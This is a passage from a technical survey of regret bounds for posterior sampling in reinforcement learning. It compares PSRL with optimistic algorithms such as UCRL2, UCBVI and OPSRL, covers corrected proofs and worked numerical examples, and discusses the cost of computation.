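Osband and colleagues took their confidence sets from the analysis of UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010. Osband and Van Roy later generalized this approach into a theorem about algorithms that search a confidence set for the MDP and policy with the highest value.

The usual analysis of such an algorithm also splits the regret into two parts. The first is the true optimal value minus the optimistic value, which is at most zero as long as the confidence set contains the true MDP. The second is the optimistic value minus the reward the chosen policy earns, which the analysis bounds using confidence widths and visit counts. If this analysis proves that, in every MDP, the regret is at most f(S, A, H, T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, then the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most 2f(S, A, H, T, 1/T) + 2.

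The factor of 2 appears because PSRL's sampled value need not be the highest in the confidence set. The proof compares both the sampled value and the true value with the optimistic one, and each comparison adds at most f to the bound. The guarantee holds even if no computer could carry out the optimistic search, because only the proof uses it.

The theorem compares guarantees, so it doesn't show that PSRL's actual regret is within a factor of two of an optimistic algorithm's. It also leaves out some of the best optimistic methods. Goo and Hong point out that it doesn't cover UCBVI, which adds bonuses during backward induction instead of searching a set of MDPs. UCBVI's optimistic values may not be the optimal values of any single MDP, so the theorem doesn't carry its minimax guarantee over to PSRL.

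Osband and Van Roy describe PSRL as *stochastically* optimistic. A random quantity X is stochastically optimistic for Y if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every convex, increasing function u. X can meet this condition with a higher average than Y, or with the same average and more spread. For example, a fair coin flip between 0 and 2 is stochastically optimistic for a certain payment of 1. Given the history, PSRL's sampled value has the same distribution as the true optimal value, so it meets the condition with equality. PSRL's estimate is often below the true value, which a standard optimistic algorithm must avoid in almost every episode.

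### Why confidence sets overestimate value

Osband and Van Roy also explained why PSRL often does much better than optimistic algorithms with similar guarantees. In one of their examples, the learner has no choices. Each episode moves it from a starting state to one of 2N other states, chosen uniformly at random, and each of these gives a fixed reward of 0 or 1. The average reward over n episodes has an error of about 1/√n, however many states there are.

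UCRL2 does much worse here because it builds a separate confidence interval for each state. Suppose there are 100 possible next states and the learner has completed 1,000 episodes, so it has seen each about 10 times. If the uncertainty in each state's reward is about 1/√10 = 0.32, an algorithm that is optimistic about all 100 states at once overestimates the value by 0.32. A posterior sample is too high in some states and too low in others. If these errors are independent, their average is about 0.32/√100 = 0.03.

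Separate intervals for each value form a box, while the plausible combinations of values form an ellipsoid inside it. The optimistic algorithm picks a corner of the box, where every estimate is as high as possible, and this increases its regret by a factor of about √S. A similar problem arises over time, because ten errors in the same direction add up to ten times one error, while ten independent errors add up to only about three times one error.

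In simulations with 1,000 episodes of data, UCRL2's value estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when it knew the transition probabilities exactly. PSRL's estimates remained stable.

An optimistic algorithm could in principle search the ellipsoid instead of the box, but this search can be NP-hard in linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its known features. Osband and Van Roy therefore argued that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable. UCBVI, published the same year, largely answered this concern for tabular MDPs because it needs only backward induction to plan.

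### From S to √S with Dirichlet priors

Osband and Van Roy used the same insight to improve the regret bound, assuming that each row of next-state probabilities has an independent Dirichlet prior. Suppose the parameters of a row's posterior add up to n, with n at least 2, and v is a fixed list of next-state values between 0 and 1. A Gaussian with a variance of 1/n and the same mean as the average of v under a sampled row is stochastically optimistic for that average. This means that the average is, in effect, no more spread out than the Gaussian.

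The variance 1/n does not depend on the number of states, so the transition error after n visits is at most of order H/√n, instead of H√(S/n). Summing this error over the visits as before gives a Bayesian regret of order H√(SAT). The explicit bound is 10H√(SAT log(4SAT)). In the running example, the rate falls from about 126,000 to about 28,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The next-state values are not a fixed list, which complicates the analysis. They come from the same sampled MDP as the row itself, and with fixed dynamics the learner may use that row again later in the episode. Osband and Van Roy handled this by comparing the error with the largest error that any fixed list of values could produce.

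The independence assumption is also restrictive. It excludes the prior in which "advance" has the same unknown success probability in states 1 and 2, and most priors that encode structure such as the layout of a production line. A Bayesian method has the most to gain from its prior in these cases.

Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate is √(HSAT), which would remove the remaining factor of √H. They reasoned that errors at different steps limit one another. If the learner falls into a state with a value close to zero, it can't lose much more during that episode.

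Experiments supported this on chains with N states and N steps per episode, in which only moving right at every step earns a reward. They measured the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1. The bounds HS√(AT), H√(SAT) and √(HSAT) predict that this number grows like N⁵, N⁴ and N³, respectively. The measured growth matched N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for a variant of PSRL that samples from the Gaussians used in the proof, and N³ for PSRL.

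### Counting information instead of errors

Other proofs use information theory instead of confidence sets. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) introduced the information ratio for bandits, which is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the expected reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, about the best action. If the ratio is always small, the learner can have high expected regret in a round only when it also expects to learn a lot about the best action.

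For PSRL, let Γ be an upper limit on the ratio and I_k the information gained in episode k. The expected regret in that episode is at most √(Γ·I_k). Over K episodes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to √(KΓ) times the square root of the total information. The learner can't gain more information than it initially lacked, so

Bayesian regret ≤ √(K × Γ × initial entropy).

The entropy can be very large if the learner has to identify the environment exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) showed that an approximate version of the environment is enough for low regret and takes far less information to learn.

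Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, applied these ideas to tabular MDPs whose dynamics may change from step to step. They first made the whole environment the learning target. The information ratio is then at most 2SAH³ and the total information is at most about 2S²AH, up to a logarithm, so the regret is at most of order √(S³A²H⁴K). In the running example this bound is about 3.6 million, or 36 times the trivial bound of HK.

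To improve on this, they grouped MDPs into cells. Two MDPs belong to the same cell if the best policy for either one earns almost as much in the other. The learner then needs to identify only the cell, which removed one factor of S from under the root and gave a claimed rate of √(S²A²H⁴K).

Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found a mistake in the proof of the sharper rate. The proof replaces each cell with a single surrogate environment, in which PSRL's policy must earn no more than it does on average across the cell. Hao and Lattimore used a lemma that does not apply to this construction. Moradipari and colleagues fixed the proof by using the posterior mean of the MDPs in the cell as the surrogate. The bound for the whole environment does not use surrogates, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

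They also obtained a better rate, λ√(HSAT), where λ is the root mean square, over the prior, of an environment's *value diameter*. The value diameter is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at the same step, plus the range of a single reward. It is at most H + 1, and at most D + 1 if the learner can get from any state to any other within D steps. In the running example, the bound is about 98,000 when λ = 11 and about 27,000 when λ = 3.

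This result comes with substantial conditions:

- The prior must treat different steps, and rewards and transitions, as independent.
- With unlimited data from Thompson sampling, it must be possible to identify the true environment.
- The best policy must have a positive probability of visiting almost every state-action pair at every step. A policy that picks one action per state can't do this when there are several actions. Moradipari and colleagues give the example of a learner restricted to ε-greedy policies, in an environment where every state is always reachable.
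- The bound holds only for large T and includes an additional constant, T_0, which depends on the prior. The researchers warn that this constant may dominate in practice.

Moradipari and colleagues conjectured that √H could replace λ and that the bound would then hold for all T.

Goo and Hong identified an obstacle to extending this approach to all priors. In a problem with 100 intermediate states and 100 actions in each, the learner lands in a random state and must pick its single correct action. Under one prior, all the states share the same correct action. The entropy is only log 100, or about 4.6, but each failure gives little information because it rules out a single action. The largest information ratio is about 17.5, and its product with the entropy is about 81.

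Under another prior, the correct action in each state is independently either 1 or 2. The entropy is about 69, but one visit to a state reveals its correct action. The ratio is about 0.36, and its product with the entropy is 25. A proof that multiplies the largest ratio by the largest entropy over both priors gets 17.5 × 69, or about 1,213. Because the regret bound depends on the square root of the product, this overstates the bound by a factor of almost four, and the factor grows with the number of states.

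### Reaching the minimax rate under any prior

In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved that vanilla PSRL reaches the minimax rate for every prior, however the prior links states, steps, rewards and transitions. For dynamics that may change from step to step, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

√(SAH³K) + S²AH²,

up to logarithms. They returned to the approach of 2013, with the posterior sampling lemma, one-step errors and confidence sets, but handled the errors more carefully.

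The transition error is (P_k − P*)·V_k, where the dot is a sum over next states. The main difficulty, which Osband and Van Roy had already faced, is that the next-state values V_k come from the same sampled model as the probabilities P_k, so their errors can be correlated.

Suppose there are 20 equally likely next states, 100 observations, and values between 0 and 10. If the values are fixed in advance, the expected error in the estimated average is at most 0.5. If an adversary can choose them after seeing the data, it will give high values to the states that happened to appear too often, and the expected error is about 1.7. In general, letting the adversary choose the values after seeing the data increases the expected error by a factor of order √S.

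Goo and Hong inserted the observed next-state frequencies, p̂, between the sampled and true probabilities. With V* for the true optimal values of the next states, the error splits into three terms:

(P_k − P*)·V_k = (P_k − p̂)·V_k + (p̂ − P*)·V* + (p̂ − P*)·(V_k − V*).

The paper calls the terms sample-aligned, truth-aligned and value mismatch. You can check the identity by multiplying out the right-hand side, where everything except P_k·V_k and P*·V_k cancels.

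The truth-aligned term compares the true probabilities with data drawn from them, using the true optimal values. These values are unknown to the learner but fixed, so standard inequalities bound the term without the factor of √S.

The sample-aligned term looks harder because V_k is random. Goo and Hong handled it by defining a test for candidate MDPs. For each row, the test compares the average next-state value under the candidate's own transition probabilities and value function with the average of that same value function over the observed next states. The true MDP's values are fixed, so it passes with high probability. Because the history determines which MDPs pass, the posterior sampling lemma implies that the sampled MDP is as likely to pass as the true one. This gives the same kind of bound for the sample-aligned term, without requiring a guarantee that holds for all possible MDPs at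 once.

The remaining term is the value mismatch. Its values depend on the data, so Goo and Hong accepted the factor of √S here and then had to show that the term is small enough for the factor not to matter in the long run.

### How the variance bound works

The inequalities that Goo and Hong used depend on variance. After n visits, the error in an estimated average is about √(variance/n), plus a smaller correction proportional to 1/n. The variance here is that of the next state's value under the true transition probabilities. It can be of order H² at a single step, so a crude bound on its sum over an episode of H steps is of order H³.

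The Bellman equation gives a much better bound. The variance at a step is the average squared value of the next state, minus the square of its average value. When we add these variances along an episode, the squared values at neighbouring steps nearly cancel. For any function v_h of the state with values between −H and H and v_{H+1} = 0, the total variance is at most 2H times the expected sum of

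|v_h(s_h) − P*·v_{h+1}|.

If v is the true optimal value function, each of these differences is the immediate reward plus the loss from taking the learner's action instead of the best one. The rewards add up to at most H, so the total variance is at most 2H² plus 2H times the regret in that episode. The variance for the sampled value function has a similar bound, with the transition errors in place of the regret. These bounds save a factor of H in the variance and √H in the regret.

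For the value mismatch, v is the difference between the sampled and true value functions. The reward appears in both and largely cancels, leaving only the errors in the sampled model and the loss from the chosen action. The total variance is at most 2H times the sum of these errors and the regret. This bound has no fixed H² term per episode, so each episode adds less variance as the learner's model and choices improve.

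Goo and Hong then summed the terms over all episodes. Each of the SAH combinations of step, state and action contributes only a logarithmic term to the sum of 1/n over all visits, so that sum is at most about SAH, up to a logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two aligned terms contribute about √(SAH × H²K) = √(SAH³K). The mismatch contributes about √(S²AH² × R), where R is the sum of the regret and the model errors.

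The quantity the proof bounds now appears on both sides of an inequality of the form x ≤ a + √(bx), which implies x ≤ 2a + b. Here a is mainly the leading term √(SAH³K) and b is S²AH², so the mismatch adds only a term that does not grow with K, apart from logarithms. The smaller 1/n corrections add another term of the same size.

A less careful proof could bound the variance of the difference by twice the sum of the separate variances. This would bring back a contribution of order H² per episode, and the mismatch would be of order √(S²AH × H²K) = S√(AH³K), the old rate.

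Goo and Hong also note that the leading term cannot be improved for every prior. Under a prior over the hard environments used to prove the minimax lower bound, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least order √(SAH³K). Under an informative prior, the regret may be much lower. The same approach gives the minimax rate for linear-mixture MDPs, whose next-state probabilities are an unknown linear combination of known models.

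### How many episodes the new bound needs

The added term S²AH² does not affect the long-run rate, but it can be the largest term for a long time. The table gives the size of each term in the running example (20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps), ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Episodes K | 2013 rate, S√(AH³K) | New leading term, √(SAH³K) | Added term, S²AH² | Trivial bound, HK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
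| 10,000 | 126,000 | 28,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 179,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| 320,000 | 716,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 894,000 | 160,000 | 100,000,000 |

At 10,000 episodes, the leading term alone would be a strong guarantee, but the full bound is 188,000, which is worse than the trivial bound HK. The full bound equals HK at 20,000 episodes and falls below it after that. The leading term exceeds the added term only beyond K = S³AH, or 320,000 episodes.

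The logarithms delay this further, because the theorem multiplies the leading term by √(βL) but the added term by βL, where β = log(c₀S²AHK²), L = 2 + log K and c₀ is an unspecified constant. If we set c₀ and the other constants to 1, the leading term exceeds the added term only after about 340 million episodes.

PSRL may not lose 160,000 early on, because the added term comes from the proof and nobody has shown that the algorithm's regret contains it. Still, the optimistic algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analysed has a stronger guarantee in this range. In the example, its bound becomes useful after about SAH = 800 episodes, ignoring logarithms. Goo and Hong think that a matching result for PSRL would require a sharper treatment of the 1/n correction but no further assumptions about the prior.

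The 2013 rate in the table assumes fixed dynamics, while the new bound allows the dynamics to change. If they may change, the 2013 argument gives a bound √H times larger, which comes to about 400,000 at 10,000 episodes.

For fixed dynamics, Goo and Hong prove a separate bound for a learner that pools its data across steps. The leading term is √(SAH²K), and the main additional terms are S²AH and SAH². At 10,000 episodes, these three terms are about 9,000, 16,000 and 8,000. A smaller term adds about 3,000, for a total of about 36,000, compared with 126,000 for the 2013 rate. Since √(SAH²K) equals √(HSAT), the bound confirms the long-run rate that Osband and Van Roy conjectured in 2017, for any prior and not only independent Dirichlet ones.

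## Guarantees for every environment

Goo and Hong's bound holds for every prior, but it is not a guarantee for every environment, because PSRL is a different algorithm under each prior. For each prior, the theorem bounds the regret of the learner that uses it, averaged over environments drawn from that same prior. A worst-case bound would fix one prior, and so one algorithm, and bound its regret in each environment separately.

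To find PSRL's regret in a particular MDP, we could apply the theorem to a prior that gives this MDP probability 1, but the result would hold only for a learner that starts with that prior. This learner samples the true MDP in every episode, follows the best policy from the start, and has zero regret.

### What the average hides

In the three-state environment, a learner with a Beta(1, 20) prior on the success probability of "advance" has a 1 in 81,000 chance per episode of trying it. If the true probability is 0.8, the learner has an 88% chance of never trying it in 10,000 episodes, in which case its regret is 3,800. The prior gives a total probability of 1 in 81,000 to environments in which advancing is best, so they would add less than 0.4 to the learner's Bayesian regret over 10,000 episodes even if it lost the maximum of 3 per episode in all of them.

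*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a bandit example in which such losses never level off. The learner knows that some safe arms pay off half the time. In a run of T rounds, its prior gives each risky arm a probability of only 1/T² of paying off three quarters of the time, so the chance that Thompson sampling ever plays a risky arm is of order 1/T. If a risky arm does pay off three quarters of the time, the learner loses about 1/4 per round for the whole run.

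Average regret can also mislead when the environment is drawn from the prior. For a fixed MDP, regret is never negative, so at most one draw in ten can have more than ten times the average regret. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) proves that this limit does not hold in a more general bandit problem where regret can be negative. For some priors, Thompson sampling has regret proportional to T in a constant fraction of runs, but gains of the same order in other runs cancel it in the average.

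### The partial converse of 2013

As the first section explained, dividing a Bayesian bound by an environment's prior probability limits the regret there. Osband and colleagues applied the same argument to any family of MDPs with prior probability q above zero:

average regret within the family ≤ Bayesian regret / q.

The Bayesian regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. So if the true MDP belongs to the family, the regret divided by T^α converges in probability to zero for every α above 1/2.

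PSRL has good asymptotic regret as long as the true MDP has positive probability under the prior. A Dirichlet prior gives every single MDP probability zero, so we have to choose a family of MDPs close to the true one. The result then describes average regret over this family, not regret in the true MDP itself.

The factor 1/q can also be very large. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 80 rows of next-state probabilities. If the prior gives each row an independent 1/2 chance of being close enough to the truth, the whole model is close enough with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, and the bound grows by a factor of about 10²⁴. Actual regret may grow more slowly than the bound. In the two-model bandit that Liu and Li studied, it grows with 1/√q instead of 1/q.

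### Why the Bayesian proof fails for a fixed environment

We can split the regret in episode k into two parts:

[V(M*, π*) − V(M_k, π_k)] + [V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k)].

In the Bayesian analysis, the first part averages to zero by the posterior sampling lemma, but for a fixed M* it can be positive in every episode. The learner with the Beta(1, 20) prior almost always samples an MDP with an optimal value of 0.30, while the true optimal value is 0.68. The second part is then zero, so the learner's returns match the sampled MDP's predictions on average and the learner does not improve.

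A worst-case proof has to show that the sampled value is optimistic often enough. Optimistic here means at least as high as the true value. The 2022 paper that introduced OPSRL, a method described below, listed a high-probability regret bound for PSRL with one unmodified sample as an open problem. In September 2026, Goo and Hong still listed minimax worst-case guarantees only for modified versions of PSRL. Any such bound for unmodified PSRL would have to restrict the prior, because some priors lead to regret proportional to T.

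There is some evidence from related problems that modification is necessary. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) constructs linear bandits with d features in which the plain method's regret grows linearly with T for a number of rounds exponential in d. In these examples, the algorithm uses the wrong noise model or prior. Methods that sample something other than a model, such as randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) and Q-learning with posterior sampling (PSQL), have worst-case bounds, which later sections discuss.

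### How many samples make optimism likely

If the true values of the possible next states are held fixed, the average value observed after n visits to a state-action pair differs from the true average by roughly σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. Posterior samples scatter around the observed average by about the same amount. If the observed average is σ/√n too low, a Gaussian sample exceeds the true average with probability 16%. If it is 3σ/√n too low, the probability drops to 0.13%.

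Estimates that far off are rare for one state-action pair, but a long run involves many pairs and many episodes. The usual remedy is to inflate the posterior by dividing its Dirichlet parameters by a number κ > 1, which makes its standard deviation about √κ times larger. With κ = 100, an estimate that was five standard deviations too low becomes half a standard deviation too low, and a sample exceeds the truth with probability 31%.

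Inflation has a Bayesian interpretation, because dividing the counts by κ is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/κ, which statisticians call tempering. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse linear bandits.

Inflation keeps the chance of optimism above some constant p. This is still too small for a proof that needs optimism at many pairs at once. With p = 0.16, for instance, ten independent samples are all optimistic only about once in 90 million attempts. To make optimism almost certain, the learner can draw J independent samples for each pair and keep the one with the highest average next-state value. All J fail to be optimistic with probability (1 − p)^J, so the learner needs

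J ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p))

to raise the chance of success to 1 − δ. The right-hand side is at most log(1/δ)/p.

The table gives the required number of samples. The last column uses the running example of 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes. If the dynamics may change from step to step, there are 800 rows, and optimism has to hold in 8 million combinations of row and episode, with a total failure probability of 0.005.

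| Chance p that one sample is optimistic | J for one row, 99% success | J for every row and episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 31 |
| 0.16 | 27 | 122 |
| 0.079 | 56 | 257 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 414 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 2,109 |

J grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, so going from one row to 8 million combinations multiplies J by less than five. J depends much more strongly on p. If a proof can only show that p is of order 1/S, the number of samples grows in proportion to S.

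### Agrawal and Jia's method

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, applied both remedies to a learner that acts for T steps without resets and knows the rewards but not the transitions. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and T times the best possible long-run average reward. The guarantee covers every MDP of finite diameter D, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. The learner doesn't need to know D.

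The algorithm divides time into epochs and ends an epoch when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, so there are at most about SA log₂ T epochs. Each epoch has three steps:

1. For every state-action pair, draw about S log(SA/ρ) lists of next-state probabilities, where ρ is the permitted failure probability.
2. Build an extended MDP in which each list counts as a separate action.
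3. Compute the best policy for the extended MDP and follow it until the epoch ends.

In each state, the best policy of the extended MDP chooses an action and the most favourable list of transition probabilities for that action. For state-action pairs that have been tried often, the lists come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (N_i + ω)/κ, where N_i is the number of observed moves to state i. Both ω and κ are proportional to log(T/ρ), and ω/κ = 6, so a next state with no observed moves has a parameter of 6.

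The difficult part of the proof is an anti-concentration inequality, which shows that a distribution is spread out enough to exceed a target with some minimum probability. Agrawal and Jia proved that one sample is optimistic with probability of order 1/S, up to a small error, so they need about S samples.

Agrawal and Jia's inequality does not work when the Dirichlet parameters are very small, so their algorithm uses a different rule for rarely tried state-action pairs. It lowers each observed frequency by a confidence margin and gives all the removed probability to one next state chosen uniformly at random, which is the most valuable state with probability 1/S. In the journal version, the rule applies until a pair has at least 12ωS⁴ visits, with ω = 720 log(T/ρ). For 20 states, that is about 1.4 billion × log(T/ρ) visits, so in any realistic run the algorithm would hardly ever sample from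 its posterior. They suspected that a better analysis could make the rule unnecessary.

### The corrected bound

The 2017 paper claimed a regret bound with leading term D√(SAT), which would have improved on the best earlier bound by a factor of √S. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, reported a mistake in the proof. One lemma's bound on the total difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities did not depend on the number of states.

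Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, showed why the lemma cannot be right. They studied the previous section's adversary, who picks the next-state values after seeing the data. With S equally likely next states, values between 0 and D and a large number n of observations, the expected error is about D√((S − 1)/(2πn)), which gives the 1.7 in the earlier example. The lemma implies that the error in that example is below 0.6 at least half the time. Qian and colleagues also proved that the error stays close to its mean, so the typical error grows like √S too.

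Agrawal and Jia acknowledged the mistake, and the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a weaker theorem. The table compares the two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column uses S = 20, A = 4, D = 10 and T = 100 million.

| Version | Regret bound | Leading term is largest when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 claim | D√(SAT) + DS^(7/4)A^(3/4)T^(1/4) + DS^(5/2)A | T ≥ S⁵A | 1.5 million |
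| 2022 theorem | DS√(AT) + DS³A² | T ≥ S⁴A³ | 5.3 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(DSAT) | | 0.28 million |

The 2022 bound holds with probability at least 1 − ρ, for ρ up to 1/(16S²), once T exceeds SA times a power of a logarithm. Its logarithmic factor is log²(SAT/ρ). The leading term is √(DS) times the lower bound and has the same order as the UCRL2 bound. Zhang and Ji's optimistic algorithm has a regret bound of √(DSAT), but Agrawal and Jia point out that it is inefficient to run because it requires optimizing over a nonconvex set.

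The conference's abstract page for *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) still gives the uncorrected bound of D√(SAT), so anyone who cites this work should use the journal version.

### OPSRL: logarithmically many samples

Agrawal and Jia left two questions open: whether fewer than about S samples are enough, and whether the dependence on S can be improved. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, answered yes to both for episodic MDPs whose dynamics may change from step to step. They assumed known rewards for simplicity. Their algorithm, OPSRL, makes three changes to PSRL:

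- It adds an imaginary state that pays 2 at every step, more than any real state can, and that the learner never leaves. The prior for each row consists of n₀ imaginary moves to this state.
- It divides all the Dirichlet parameters by κ.
- It draws J samples for every row. During backward induction, it uses the sample with the highest average next-state value.

The proof needs a sharper anti-concentration inequality. Agrawal and Jia had rewritten a Dirichlet draw in terms of independent Beta variables and then used a general theorem about sums, which lost a factor of S. Tiapkin and colleagues worked with the exact density of the average next-state value and showed that its chance of exceeding a target is at least a constant times the corresponding Gaussian probability. With their choice of κ, a sample is optimistic with probability at least (1 − Φ(1))/2, or about 0.079, for any S. Here Φ(1)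 = 0.841 is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below 1.

The required number of samples is therefore 12.1 × log(2SAHK/δ), rounded up, which is 257 in the running example with δ = 0.01. Optimism then spreads backwards through the episode. If the estimated values at step h + 1 are at least the true ones, and at least one sample gives an average no lower than the true average, then the estimated Q-values at step h are also at least the true ones.

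The rest of the proof follows the analysis of UCBVI. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

√(SAH³K·L³) + S²AH³·L³,

where L is of order log(HSAK/δ). Apart from logarithms, the first term is H√(SAT), the minimax rate. This bound holds in every tabular MDP, whether or not the learner's prior resembles it.

The bound becomes useful only after many episodes. In the running example, its second term is 1.6 million even without logarithms, compared with 160,000 for the added term in Goo and Hong's Bayesian bound. The first term exceeds the second only after S³AH³ = 32 million episodes. If L is just log(HSAK/δ), the factor L^(3/2) also multiplies the first term by about 90.

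### Using a quantile instead of samples

Earlier in 2022, *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) had introduced Bayes-UCBVI, which reaches the minimax rate and in principle needs no random sampling. It also adds an imaginary state with a high reward. For each row, it finds a high quantile of the posterior distribution of the average next-state value and uses this as an upper bound during backward induction. With high probability, its regret is at most of order √(SAH³K)·L + S²AH³·L², which has smaller logarithms than OPSRL's bound.

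There is no formula for the quantile, so the paper suggests estimating it from B posterior samples, which makes planning take B times as much computation. But the theorem requires a quantile so high that, in the running example, the posterior probability of exceeding it after 1,000 visits to a row is about 1 in 10²³. No feasible number of samples is enough to estimate such a quantile, so a practical version has to use a much lower one, which the theorem does not cover.

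### What the added optimism costs

Backward induction for one sampled model in the running example takes about HS²A = 16,000 multiplications. OPSRL with 257 samples per row takes about 4.1 million and must also draw the extra rows. The factor by which the work increases grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, but here it is 257. A lazy variant reduces the computation by planning only at the states the learner visits, and its regret bound has the same order. Agrawal and Jia's method needs more samples, of order S, but draws them only once per epoch.

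A less obvious effect of κ is extra exploration. In the running example, the theorem for OPSRL requires κ of about 100, so 1,000 visits count as only 10. The two well-tried arms from the first section had 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 plays each, and with the full counts Thompson sampling almost never plays the worse one. Dividing the counts by 100 gives distributions of roughly Beta(6, 4) and Beta(4, 6), and the worse arm then gets the higher draw 17% of the time.

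The learner also takes the best of many samples, and the largest of 257 Gaussian samples is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Since inflation makes the standard deviation ten times larger, the learner overestimates each row by about 28 of the original standard deviations. A row needs nearly 800 times as many visits to shrink this excess to one original standard deviation.

The imaginary state adds even more optimism. In the running example, n₀ has to be at least about 15,000, but a row can receive at most one real visit per episode, or 10,000 in total, so the imaginary data would outweigh the real data throughout the run.

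In practice, the designer can choose a much smaller n₀ than the theorem's. Tiapkin and colleagues tested OPSRL on a grid world with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps per episode. They presumably used a smaller n₀, because the theorem's value would have outweighed the data there too. Over 10,000 episodes, OPSRL's regret was similar to PSRL's and lower than that of RLSVI and two versions of UCBVI. The test used only one environment and four random seeds.

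## The cost of planning for a sampled model

The proofs for PSRL assume that the learner solves every sampled MDP exactly, and they do not count the computation this takes. Backward induction computes one Q-value for each combination of step, state and action, and each Q-value needs an average over S next states. One plan therefore takes about S²AH multiplications. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as the standard amount of computation per episode for algorithms that plan with a model.

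In an environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, one plan takes a billion multiplications (1,000² × 10 × 100). A processor that performs 10 billion per second needs a tenth of a second. That time is negligible if an episode is a day's production in a factory. But if the episodes come from a fast simulator, the learner may spend almost all of its time planning.

A learner must also plan many times. With fixed dynamics, the minimax rate √(SAH²K) drops below the trivial bound HK only after SA = 10,000 episodes, or about 17 minutes of planning. Goo and Hong's Bayesian bound for PSRL does so after roughly ten million episodes, or about 12 days of planning.

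### Updating, drawing and solving

Solving the model is only one of three costs in each episode. The table gives all three for the 1,000-state example.

| Task | Operations | Fixed dynamics | Dynamics that change with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the transition beliefs | H additions | 100 | 100 |
| Draw the next-state probabilities | one Gamma draw per entry | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Solve the model | S²AH multiplications | 1 billion | 1 billion |

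With Dirichlet beliefs, updating takes almost no computation. If the dynamics are fixed, drawing a model takes little time compared with solving it, because the learner draws each row once and uses it at all 100 steps. If the dynamics change between steps, the learner needs as many Gamma draws as multiplications, and each draw takes longer than a multiplication, so drawing the model can take longer than solving it. The model also has a billion entries, which fill 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

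In many environments an action can lead to only a few next states. If there are at most N of them, computing a plan takes NSAH multiplications, or 10 million in the example with N = 10. An algorithm that plans with observed frequencies gets this reduction automatically, because impossible transitions never appear in its data. PSRL doesn't, because a Dirichlet prior with all positive parameters gives every next state some probability in every sample. To get the same reduction with PSRL, the designer has to build the list of possible next states into the prior.

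### What optimistic algorithms pay

Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 search a whole set of models, but in a tabular MDP this doesn't take far more computation than solving one. UCRL2 limits the next-state probabilities separately for each state-action pair, so backward induction can choose the most favourable probabilities for each pair as it goes.

Suppose the observed frequencies of three next states are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their values are 0, 5 and 10, and the frequencies may change by a total of 0.4. Moving 0.2 from the first state to the third gives the highest possible average value, 5.5 instead of 3.5. Finding this change takes little more work than computing the average. *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2019) lists the same computation time per episode, NSAH up to logarithmic factors, for UCRL2 and for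 two optimistic algorithms that reach the minimax rate, UCBVI and EULER.

The computational argument for sampling concerns more complicated sets of models, such as the ellipsoids from an earlier section. Searching these sets can be NP-hard in a linear bandit, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Suppose each arm is a list of 30 entries, each +1 or −1, which gives about a billion arms, and the mean reward is the sum of the entries multiplied by 30 unknown weights. Thompson sampling draws the weights and then finds the best arm by giving each entry the sign of its weight. An optimistic learner must also add each arm's uncertainty, which depends on pairs of entries. Choosing signs to maximize such an expression includes the max-cut problem on graphs, which is NP-hard, as a special case.

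This example has one step per episode and far too many arms to list, whereas a learner with 10 actions per state can compute a bonus for each action. The nearest equivalent in a tabular MDP would be a set of models that links different rows, because the learner could then no longer choose the best row for each state-action pair separately. Osband and Van Roy left open in 2017 whether an algorithm could search such sets efficiently in finite MDPs. The question matters less now that UCBVI plans by backward induction alone, and PSRL has no clear computational advantage over the best optimistic algorithms for tabular problems.

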